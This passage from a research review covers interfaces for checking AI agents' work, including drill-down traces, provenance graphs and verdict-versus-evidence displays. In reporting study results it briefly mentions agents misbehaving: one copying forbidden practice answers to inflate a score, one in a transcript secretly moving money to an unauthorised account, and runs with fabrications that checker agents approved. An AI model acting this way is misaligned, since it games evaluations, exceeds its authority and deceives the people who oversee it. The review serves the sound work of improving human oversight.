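Participants who had links were best at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. But the interface marked the incorrect claims in red, in the sentence and in the panel, so participants could rate claims accurately just by noticing the colour. The experiment therefore tested links and an automatic checker together. The checker also made no mistakes, because the researchers had placed the marks themselves. The detector that Yang and colleagues built missed 13% of unfaithful claims, and readers used to seeing errors in red might trust a missed one more than they otherwise would. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group with only links and a group with only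 red marks.

The group with code comes closest to having evidence without a verdict. It rated correct statements 2.37 points higher than wrong ones, so the evidence did help. But its average rating for wrong statements was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, which could mean that some people found the errors and others didn't. The experiment recorded ratings instead of decisions to accept or reject, so we can't tell from it what share of the errors people caught.

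*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that shows how densely verified claims fill a text. Among the 81 participants, those with the display rated true texts 4.15 points above fabricated ones, while those without any signal couldn't tell them apart. The study used idealised marks, so this suggests how much a flawless checker could help, but a real checker would make mistakes.

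Links without such marks seem to save effort. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* had 60 people check texts in which some figures had been swapped for similar ones. With links, they found the task 14% easier and felt 5% more confident in their answers. The HANSEL interface also made people faster, but it did not clearly help them correct more answers.

### Sources with and without an explanation

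The best evidence on catching errors comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong one gave the right one, so the accuracy figures convert directly into catch rates and false-alarm rates:

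| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |
| False-alarm rate | 33% | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d') | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Some d' values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Sources raised the catch rate by ten points and lowered the false-alarm rate by six, so people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation lowered both rates, so people accepted more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong.

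An account of agent work is a kind of explanation, so the most relevant comparison is between explanations with and without sources. In this study, people caught 23% of wrong answers when the explanation had sources and 17% when it didn't. The 23% was about the same as with no supporting material at all, but people with sources also rejected fewer correct answers. The sources were relevant and mostly accurate web pages listed below the answer. A link from each claim to the exact passage would be quicker to follow and might help more, but the study didn't test that.

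With sources alone, people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, partly because three in five participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the difference may not be due to the sources. People took about 20 seconds longer to judge answers with sources alone than bare answers. When the answer was wrong, sources also raised average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though most people had accepted it.

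Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People caught 30% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may also have been easier. Still, the result suggests that links showing the arithmetic behind a claim could help, because a reader can notice that the numbers don't fit the claim without knowing anything else about the subject.

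*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested how source icons and confidence signals affect people who can't follow them up. Each of 5,151 Americans saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a medicine, with source icons, a signal of high or low confidence, or no signal. Ratings of the answers' accuracy did not differ reliably between the types of signal, or between any type and no signal. But people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62, although the researchers had assigned these marks regardless of whether the answer was right. The difference between ratings of right and wrong answers was the same size (3.77 against 3.62).

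In interviews for the same project, one person thought a link made it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research", and another took high confidence to mean the AI had already checked its answer. In the experiment, the type of signal stopped affecting people's trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. People who read an agent's account usually don't find out whether it is right before deciding what to do.

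## Does it help to move from a summary down to the agent's individual steps?

Claim links can't lead a reader to something the account leaves out, but drill-down might, because it covers the whole run. A reader can move from the summary to a stage of the work, then to a single step and its raw record. The finance manager could open "removed 400 unused folders", find the step in which the agent chose 90 days as the cut-off, and then open the list of deleted folders. She might notice the tax folder there even though the account never mentioned it.

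The record of an agent's steps often contains evidence of its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found that in 72% of them, something earlier in the record contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction, so a person reading the record could have found a contradiction the agents ignored in about 63% of the failures. In the other 28%, only a reader with knowledge from outside the record could have caught the error.

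In 44 of the runs in the same study, a checking agent approved something it should have rejected. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. To catch all these faults, a reader would have to check where facts came from, what state the files or web pages were in, and whether the agent was working on the task the user had set.

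### What a drill-down display shows at each level

The top level can describe the agent's process, its answer, or the conditions the answer has to meet. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one display of each type for finished Magentic-UI runs. The flowchart shows the main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order. The citation display justifies the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that open screenshots. The specification display lists requirements and assumptions. Requirements must hold for the answer to be right, and someone can write them before the run starts. Assumptions are hard-to-predict choices the agent made during the run that affect the answer.

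For the storage job, a flowchart might show the steps "list folders, check last use, delete, compare bills". The citation display would look much like the account the finance manager already has, but with links added. The specification display could include the assumption "a folder that nobody has opened for 90 days is not needed". She could dispute that assumption without reading any of the steps.

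The lower levels also have to be divided somehow, and *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides them by time and subject matter. Its assistant follows the log of a data-analysis agent and rewrites it at five levels of detail, which the reader moves between with a slider. The agent emits a marker whenever it finishes a stage, such as cleaning the data, and the assistant divides the log at those markers. If the agent places a marker too early, every level above the raw log will be divided in the wrong place.

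*Agent ATO* (2026) builds its overview directly from the log, drawing each of a coding agent's interactions on a timeline. Hovering over one shows a short label, such as the command that runs the tests, and highlights every other interaction with that label, so repeated searches or test runs are easy to spot. Clicking on one opens the command's output, timing and tool results. Working from the log leaves less room for a misleading summary, but it suits programmers better than finance managers. A data scientist interviewed by Chen and colleagues complained that existing tools showed so much code that it was hard to tell whether the system was cleaning data or training a model.

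At the lowest level, a web agent's display can show screenshots or live pages. A screenshot doesn't change later, but it may miss things. Magentic-UI sometimes took one before a page had loaded, or cited text that was below the captured area, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to capture the missing views by hand for their study. On a live page the reader can scroll, change a filter and see what happens, but the page may have changed since the agent's visit. A live page is also little use for checking destructive actions. If the finance manager reopened the storage system, she would see only that the folders were gone.

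### What people missed with an ordinary trace

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve participants used the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online order, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question. These errors remained after participants had the chance to correct the agent.

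The three participants who noticed that the agent had estimated the youth ticket price still didn't reach the right answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because she happened to be watching at the right moment. In most of the failed recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. A trace lists what an agent did, so it has no entry for this omission.

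Four participants looked mainly at the final answer instead of the trace, and four checked further only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. This is a sensible way to save time, but a wrong figure that looks plausible won't prompt people to check the agent's steps. Even after noticing that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, one participant decided to trust it.

Some of these errors were also matters of opinion. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed the problem, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. An interface can show which price the agent used, but it can't settle which price is right.

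### Showing the process, the evidence or the assumptions first

The second study compared the three displays described above. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished runs by a Magentic-UI agent based on GPT-4o. Each display came with three runs, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The researchers made the displays by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist also showed it as met. Participants could judge the result correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell. The researchers accepted this last answer as right for some runs.

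| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right results accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Average time per result | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The sensitivity figures use the rates in the table, with the standard correction for the perfect score. Based on them, the citation display seems to have made people more suspicious than the flowchart did, but no better at telling right from wrong. The list of requirements and assumptions does seem to have helped them with that.

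This evidence is weak. Each display had its own set of runs, so the specification display may have had easier ones. The gap between 39% and 65% is 9 versus 15 judgments out of 23, which chance could just about produce. The figures for right results rest on a single run per display. People also spent a third longer with the requirements and assumptions, and opened the original trace eight times, versus four with the flowchart and two with the citations. They may have caught more errors because they read more.

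When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can carry out a reasonable plan badly. It can go to the right website, open the right page and read the price from the wrong row, and a flowchart will still show three sensible boxes. The storage flowchart has the same problem. A careful person might also list the folders, check when people last used them, delete the old ones and compare the bills, and nothing in those four boxes would lead the manager to the tax records.

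Evidence on the screen had a similar effect. Four participants said they accepted a wrong answer partly because the display showed supporting material. Some had not viewed all of that material, particularly when one claim had several screenshots.

Showing the agent's process is still useful, because six participants used it to find errors or gaps. One noticed that the task called for reviews by people with children and that the agent never checked whether the reviewers had children. Some participants felt lost when they saw only a list of requirements and assumptions, and one found the context "very torn apart". On average, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference, but those who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

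Participants particularly valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find, both of which a list of completed steps leaves out. Six people praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant ranked the specification display first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas the other two displays gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any". An entry such as "youth ticket price: not found" lets a reader see and question an omission.

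The researchers wrote that entry by hand in this study, but a real product would need an assistant to write it. AI judges of clinical notes did little better than guessing at finding what was missing, so an automatic list of assumptions could leave out the one that matters. Some participants in the third study also suspected that the list of assumptions was incomplete when it was short or empty.

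### Linking the requirements to the full trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the best features of the earlier displays in an interface that listed requirements and assumptions below the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an entry scrolled to the relevant line of the trace and highlighted part of a screenshot, and clicking the highlight led back to the entry. The interface also linked to the original websites.

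Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. The agent now used GPT-5, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Overall accuracy barely differed (77.1% with the new interface against 72.9%), but the paper's breakdown of confidence ratings makes it possible to work out how many errors people caught:

| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface |
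|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right results rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time per result | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught 54% of the wrong results with each interface. The new interface led to two more correct judgments, both because false alarms fell from two to none. With only 24 wrong results per interface, a real difference in either direction is possible, but the study gives no sign that the new interface helped people catch errors.

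The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a right result were 1.4 points more confident than people who accepted a wrong one, so a reader who accepted an answer with a 3 had more reason to look again than one who accepted it with a 5. With the combined interface, people were slightly more confident in the wrong results they accepted than in the right ones. These averages rest on 11 missed errors per interface, and the researchers' estimate of the effect ranges from almost nothing to very large.

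The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be one cause. The ticks were based on the agent's own claims, so they appeared even where the agent was wrong. One participant said a tick made the system seem "100% confident". The three symbols are in effect verdicts, and the study can't separate their effect from the drill-down's.

People also tended to check what was easy to check. Many verified the arithmetic, or compared a screenshot with the text, and missed an error elsewhere. All twelve participants thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, but an interface built from the agent's own steps gave them little help in checking this. One participant could check whether particular facts were right but not whether the search was complete.

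The study may have understated the difference between the interfaces, because participants had an ordinary browser and many used it to redo the task themselves, which can lead to the right answer with any display. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so the 54% is probably higher than either interface would achieve in ordinary use.

### Reopening the pages the agent used

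The HANSEL interface avoids long traces by leaving out most of the run. Zhang and colleagues first measured how much of a trace a reader needs. In 96 runs by web agents, they marked by hand the steps that showed how the agent had reached its answer. An average run had 12 steps across five pages, but only about three steps and two pages mattered. The rest was loading home pages, scrolling, repeated attempts and dead ends.

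To select the useful pages, HANSEL groups consecutive steps at the same web address into one page, then gives a language model the user's question, the agent's answer and the list of pages. The model returns the pages that led to the answer and the exact text or setting to highlight on each. HANSEL opens these pages live and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters, so the reader sees each page in the state the agent reached. In one task, the user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park, Michigan. The reopened page still had the right filter and sort order, so a reader who noticed the mistake only had to change the town to see the right answer.

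Compared with the researchers' own selection, 80% of the pages the model chose were correct, and it found 86% of the pages it should have found. A reader who sees only these pages will therefore sometimes miss one that matters. HANSEL also instructs the model to leave out failed searches, blocked pages and any plan the agent abandoned. This keeps the display short, but it would hide a failed search for the youth ticket price, the sort of thing the Magentic-UI participants most wanted to see. HANSEL reveals one kind of gap. When a user asked for the accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, the agent answered from what its model already knew. In a case like that there is no page to display, and the reader can take the empty space as a warning.

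In the controlled study, participants submitted the right answer in 82.1% of cases with HANSEL and 75.0% with an ordinary interface that had source links, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were also faster with HANSEL, taking 130 seconds per correct answer against 168. Both interfaces included the agent's full trace. HANSEL's accuracy gain was two cases out of 28 both when the agent had been right and when it had been wrong. These figures are stricter than the share of mistakes caught, because a participant who spotted a mistake but couldn't find the right answer counted as wrong.

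Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, while only four more answers out of 56 were right. The average combines right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from it how much of the extra confidence was justified.

In the screen recordings of cases that ended with a right answer, people using the ordinary interface spent time switching repeatedly between the agent's answer and their own browser. In 10 of 42 cases they began by redoing the task themselves. With HANSEL, they opened the selected pages first in 44 of 46 cases and never began in their own browser. They finished half of these cases without leaving the interface, compared with two of 42 with the ordinary interface.

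So HANSEL saved time largely by replacing people's own searches with live pages a model had chosen, which works well as long as the model chooses the right pages. Some participants treated the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others made the same "reasonable process" mistake that people made with a flowchart. They looked mainly at whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

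### Showing what depended on what

An ordinary trace lists steps in the order they happened, but step 40 may use a file from step 3 and have nothing to do with step 39. A provenance graph shows these dependencies with arrows between two kinds of node: the agent's actions, and the things they used or produced, such as files and figures. The finance manager could follow the arrows back from the deletion to the list of folders, and then to the query that contained the figure 90.

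Most logs don't record such arrows, so software has to reconstruct them. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) first draws exact arrows, which link two actions when the later one's inputs include the name, path or identifier of something the earlier one produced. It then collects weaker clues, such as a value that appears in one tool's output and later in another tool's input, and uses a language model to refine the graph. It rejects any change that would make an action depend on a later one. It also distinguishes exact arrows, possible arrows and the model's changes, so a reader can see which arrows are guesses.

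One of their examples is a physics calculation about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The agent calculates several separate quantities and combines them into one constant. It then uses that constant to calculate two energy shifts, which both feed into the final answer. In the log, these steps are scattered among long tool outputs. In the graph, a reader can see that a mistake in the constant would affect everything after it, so the constant is a good place to start checking. But an arrow shows only that a value passed from one step to another, not whether the later step used it correctly.

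Wu and colleagues demonstrate their system on examples and have begun to compare the arrows in its graphs with 234 that they marked by hand in ten traces, but they have not tested whether the graphs help people find errors. The system in *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar graph while a scientific agent is still working. Specialists in AI, neuroscience and biology reported that it improved their understanding, but such ratings are weak evidence that people would catch more mistakes.

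A graph built only from completed actions still leaves out the options the agent turned down. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that includes them by showing a research agent's run as a tree, with the user's goal at the root and side branches for directions the agent postponed or ruled out. Clicking a ruled-out branch shows the reason the agent recorded. For the storage job, such a tree might show that the agent considered moving old folders to an archive but decided against it.

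Fourteen researchers reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one with Atlas and one with a chat window and document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, mostly papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings. The median rating for how well people could see what the agent had decided was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. The chat log contained the same rejected and postponed directions, but participants had trouble finding them. Suh and colleagues point out that they measured people's impressions, which doesn't establish that people checked the work more accurately.

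In one reported case, drilling down corrected a false impression. During a week of free use, a participant concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset. A single case can't show how often this happens, but an account can easily omit this kind of error.

Other decisions are too small to appear in such a tree. Before building Atlas, the researchers interviewed 12 people who regularly used agents for research. One had discovered by accident that an agent had set the sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. Another had lost an entire experiment to one incorrect condition in the code, which he caught only because he knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A tree of research directions might not show either mistake, so the reader would have to go down to the code with some idea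 of what to look for.

### Finding facts in a trace

Gains are clearest in studies that test how well people can find or understand information in a trace, without asking them to accept or reject a result. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that shows an agent's run in several views, including a feed of its actions, a chart of how it spent its time, and the files it produced. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run using this interface, and as many about a different run using the agent's ordinary dashboard. Both interfaces contained the same information.

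People took 38% less time per question with AgentGUI than with the ordinary dashboard (90 seconds versus 145). On questions about how the agent had spent its time, the reported p-value of 0.008 is the lowest the researchers' test can produce with eight people, so every participant must have been faster with AgentGUI. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, a statistically significant difference, though one score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average. If that score belonged to a single participant, the other seven averaged about 84%.

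These gains don't show that people would catch more wrong results. The questions were about particular facts in the trace, and the quiz included guidance on where to look. The same material could have been used to test judgment. In one of the four runs, the agent had to write instructions to help a model answer medical questions. It copied the answers to the practice questions into those instructions, which the task forbade, and the score fell from 100% on the practice questions to 42% on the final test. The study didn't measure whether people with AgentGUI would have been more likely to reject that result.

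*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's run as connected steps. Its design is based on interviews with 12 experienced users, who distrusted summaries written by agents and wanted to see recorded actions. In a controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with VibeTrace than with ordinary logs, with gains in both accuracy and efficiency. Diagnosing an error is closer to the finance manager's problem than looking up a fact is.

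Even so, someone asked to diagnose an error already knows that there is one. The finance manager has an account that seems fine, so she first has to suspect that something is wrong. Once she did, VibeTrace would probably help by showing her which step went wrong. To find out whether it would also make her suspicious in the first place, a study would need to mix sound runs with faulty ones. VibeTrace also lets users correct a step and continue from there, which is a way to dispute an account.

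The remaining studies are smaller or have results that are easier to explain in other ways. In the test of MUSE, 15 people did data-analysis tasks, about five in each of three conditions. Those with MUSE took 17 minutes on average, 35% less than one comparison group and 9% less than the other, and were more confident in their results. MUSE also warned users about suspicious steps and suggested repairs, so these features, rather than its levels of detail, may have saved the time. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) tested a graph display on five people, who had to find traces with features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. Everyone used the two interfaces in the same order, so practice may have helped with the second. A repeated command is also much easier to see in a picture than in a text log.

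### Faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate

Two studies in this group, those of HANSEL and the combined Magentic-UI interface, asked people to judge finished results without telling them which were wrong. Across both studies, people judged 32 of 52 wrong results correctly (62%) with a drill-down interface and 30 of 52 (58%) with an ordinary one. Combining the studies is crude, because one counted corrected answers and the other counted rejections. With so few judgments, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of more than 20.

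The effects on time and confidence are more consistent. In both studies, people were faster and their average confidence rose, although the combined interface saved little time overall. Faster checking helps if people still catch as many errors, since they can review more results or spend longer on the risky ones. But higher confidence may lead them to stop looking sooner. In the Magentic-UI study, the people who felt surer after a mistake had usually seen a sensible process, some evidence and a row of ticks, all of which can accompany a wrong answer.

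Moving from a summary down to individual steps helps most when readers already know what they are looking for. For readers who don't, the most promising addition is a top level that lists the agent's assumptions, what it failed to find and what it decided against. This gives them something specific to doubt before they open any steps. The only comparison that supports such a list used different runs for each display, so the next test should show everyone the same runs, with and without the assumptions, and leave out the ticks.

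## Should the assistant give its verdict or only the evidence?

The green ticks in the combined Magentic-UI interface acted as verdicts, but an assistant that checks an agent's account doesn't have to give one. It can show the searches it made, the passages it found most relevant, its reasoning, its verdict, a confidence score, or any mix of these. For the claim "removed 400 unused folders", the finance manager might see a list of folders with the dates when people last opened them, or the same list followed by "Accurate (95%)". The second display takes less effort because she can just agree with the verdict, but she may also agree when the assistant is wrong.

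### Nine displays from one assistant

In the most thorough comparison, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Their assistant, a separately trained version of Gemini, splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotes, explains what the quotes imply for each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. Each of these five steps produces its own block of text, so the researchers could show or hide blocks and keep everything else the same.

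They ran the assistant 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. The assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided people did better. The main comparison uses only these 280 sentences, because they are the kind a company would want people to check.

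One group of raters worked without help, and nine other groups each saw a different display. One display had only the search results, and another added the selected quotes, which the researchers call evidence. Six combined reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores in different ways, and the last showed two opposed traces side by side. Each display carried warnings that it could be misleading.

Without help, raters were right 67.3% of the time. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but the appendix and the breakdown below both fit 67.3%.) With search results and evidence they were right 73.3% of the time, and no other display produced a statistically significant gain. Search results alone gave 68.7%, so the selection of quotes seems to have mattered. The gain to 73.3% is less certain than its p-value of 0.023 implies, because that is the lowest of nine p-values. If no display had any effect,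 at least one of the nine would still be that low nearly one time in five.

### When the assistant was right and when it was wrong

The averages hide a large difference between displays, which appears when the sentences are split by whether the assistant's verdict was right:

| | No help | Search results and evidence | Evidence, reasoning and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right, assistant's verdict right | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
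| Raters right, assistant's verdict wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% | about 45% |
| Raters right overall | 67.3% | 73.3% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its column and the assistant's 60.5% accuracy. Showing reasoning and a verdict together raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score to this display, or showing a verdict with only a confidence score, also led to significant over-reliance. A verdict shown alone lowered accuracy on the assistant's mistakes too, but the drop could have been due to chance. Evidence with search results was the only display that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

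An assistant that reached the wrong conclusion could still help raters, since its searches may have found the right page. Hiding the verdict keeps the search results and removes the part most likely to be wrong.

Whether a verdict helps depends on how often the assistant is right. If the rates in the table held everywhere, the display with a verdict would beat evidence alone once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. The study gives this some support, since some of the other displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident. The data therefore don't justify a rule such as "never show a verdict."

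The table also doesn't let readers calculate how often people caught false sentences. It separates the assistant's right and wrong verdicts, but the paper groups wrong verdicts that approve a false sentence with those that reject a true one. The study therefore shows that evidence improved judgment overall, but not that people caught more false sentences.

### Two opposed traces

In the ninth display, raters saw two full outputs from the assistant, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each included searches, quotes, reasoning and a verdict, but no confidence score. The design resembles a one-round debate, a method that has its own research literature.

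Raters with the opposed traces were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than with no help and significantly less often than with evidence. They didn't over-rely on the assistant, but they also gained nothing when one side was right. The simplest explanation is that many ignored the material, which was twice as long as the next longest display. The assistant also hadn't been trained to argue for a side, so the result is weak evidence about better-made opposing cases. It does show that adding a contradictory verdict can remove both the harm and the benefit of a verdict.

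### Practised raters gained nothing from evidence

The researchers later tested the same pool of raters again, when the raters had more practice. Unaided raters were now right 74.1% of the time on the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score together were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters.

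Practice also complicates the paper's headline result. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict on sentences where it was confident and used the majority vote of several people on the rest. Accuracy over the whole set was 87.7% for the assistant alone, 89.3% with unaided people from the first wave, and 91.3% with people who had evidence. But the people with evidence could have taken part before, and when practised people later worked unaided, accuracy was 90.3%. Around half of the apparent gain from evidence may therefore come from experience.

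Paying for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance either. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, unaided raters were more accurate with the bonus offer than without it (67.1% against 61.4%). But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on these sentences than unaided raters.

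People who review agents' work every week will become practised, and a display that helped them at first may later make no difference or worsen their judgments. Most studies test people only once, so they can't detect this.

### Two candidate answers, and tasks split into parts

An assistant might soften its verdict by offering two answers instead of one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this by showing people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. The test used the questions about which the model was least confident, drawn from reading comprehension, factual research, science, logic puzzles and deception detection.

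Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Showing two candidate answers clearly improved people's answers only on questions the AI had got right. Even when the model was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so showing two answers seems to have worked much like giving a single verdict.

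The same researchers tried splitting each question into parts. GPT-5-mini divided a question into about nine smaller ones on average, answered them, and passed the ones it was unsure of to a person. It then combined all the answers into one. This helped when the parts were separate facts to look up. On 20 factual research questions, the majority answer was right on 9 without help and 11 with this method. On 16 questions about long stories, the number rose from 6 to 10. But across all the questions, accuracy was no better than without help.

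In the deception detection task, people had to say whether an AI in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. With the split, the final answer was wrong for all 17 transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered them all itself with high confidence, but none of them covered whether the agent was acting suspiciously.

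The account of the storage cleanup could fail in the same way. An assistant might confirm that the agent listed the folders, that it deleted 400 of them and that the bill fell by 18%, without checking whether the agent should have deleted them.

### Evidence within reach of a verdict

The assistant can show a verdict and let the reader open the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this design in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 people who checked eight claims of the kind professional fact-checkers handle. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened to show the evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third only a restatement of the verdict and score.

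Participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research". They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, a sensitivity (d') of about 1.0. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these choices. Participants used the verdict more often when the certainty score was high (63%) than when it was low (47%).

In the study by Warren and colleagues, people named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than any other source of information. Most people opened the evidence, but explanations made some less likely to do so. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. In the study by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened a linked source. Part of the difference is probably that Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen.

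Every group in *Show me the evidence* had both the evidence and a verdict, so the experiment can't show that the evidence caused the good decisions or what people would do without a verdict. Choosing "do more research" also took little effort, since nobody had to do the research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same experiment, adds that people relied less on the AI and were more confident when they used the evidence. But people decided for themselves whether to use it, and those who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look. *Show me the evidence* found that people with low trust used the evidence more, which fits that explanation.

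While preparing the study, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false, and had three of them think aloud as they worked. These three tended to read the evidence and pay little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make people engage with the AI's output. Three people are too few to prove anything, but their behavior suggests that short, readable evidence can make a verdict unnecessary. This may not hold for a record hundreds of steps long.

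Participants also had trouble judging the evidence. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some people took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. Agents' records are full of numbers, so a reader could easily make the same mistake with them.

### How a verdict shifts the threshold

A verdict could shift people's threshold for saying yes without changing how well they tell yes cases from no cases. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. The AI's help was right 70% of the time. Some groups saw its recommendation, with or without further material, and one group could explore evidence and uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

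The study measures the threshold with a quantity called the criterion, calculated from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A criterion (c) of zero means a person leans neither way, and a higher c means they need more evidence before saying yes, which here means rejecting a result. In the earlier example of 100 results, c is 1.08 for interface A and 0.26 for interface B. Reviewers using B were readier to reject results than those using A, who rejected very few.

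People who worked without AI had a criterion of about 1.16, so they were reluctant to say a theme was present. All three displays with a recommendation lowered this criterion significantly, by between 0.19 and 0.34, while evidence without a recommendation barely changed it. Knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but didn't stop recommendations from lowering their criterion. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation.

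Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. But people started far from neutral and the recommendations moved them closer to it, so it isn't obvious that the shift did any harm in this task. It would matter more when reviewing agents' work, where saying yes might mean accepting a result, and a lower threshold for saying yes would let more errors through.

The assistant can also give arguments for and against several options, which falls between a recommendation and bare evidence. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal social media posts under German law and choose the legal provision each post broke. One group saw a single recommended provision with a reason, another saw pros and cons for several provisions with none selected, and a third worked without AI. Each person with AI help received correct help on one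 illegal post and deliberately incorrect help on another.

When the help was wrong, people who were given pros and cons chose the right provision more often than people who were given a recommendation, and their mistakes were legally closer to the right answer. When the help was right, people with a recommendation were faster. The recommendation did not improve the reasons that people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse. This is a drawback of giving a verdict, because someone who disputes an account needs to give reasons. A test of accept-or-reject decisions would not measure this.

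### The case for verdicts

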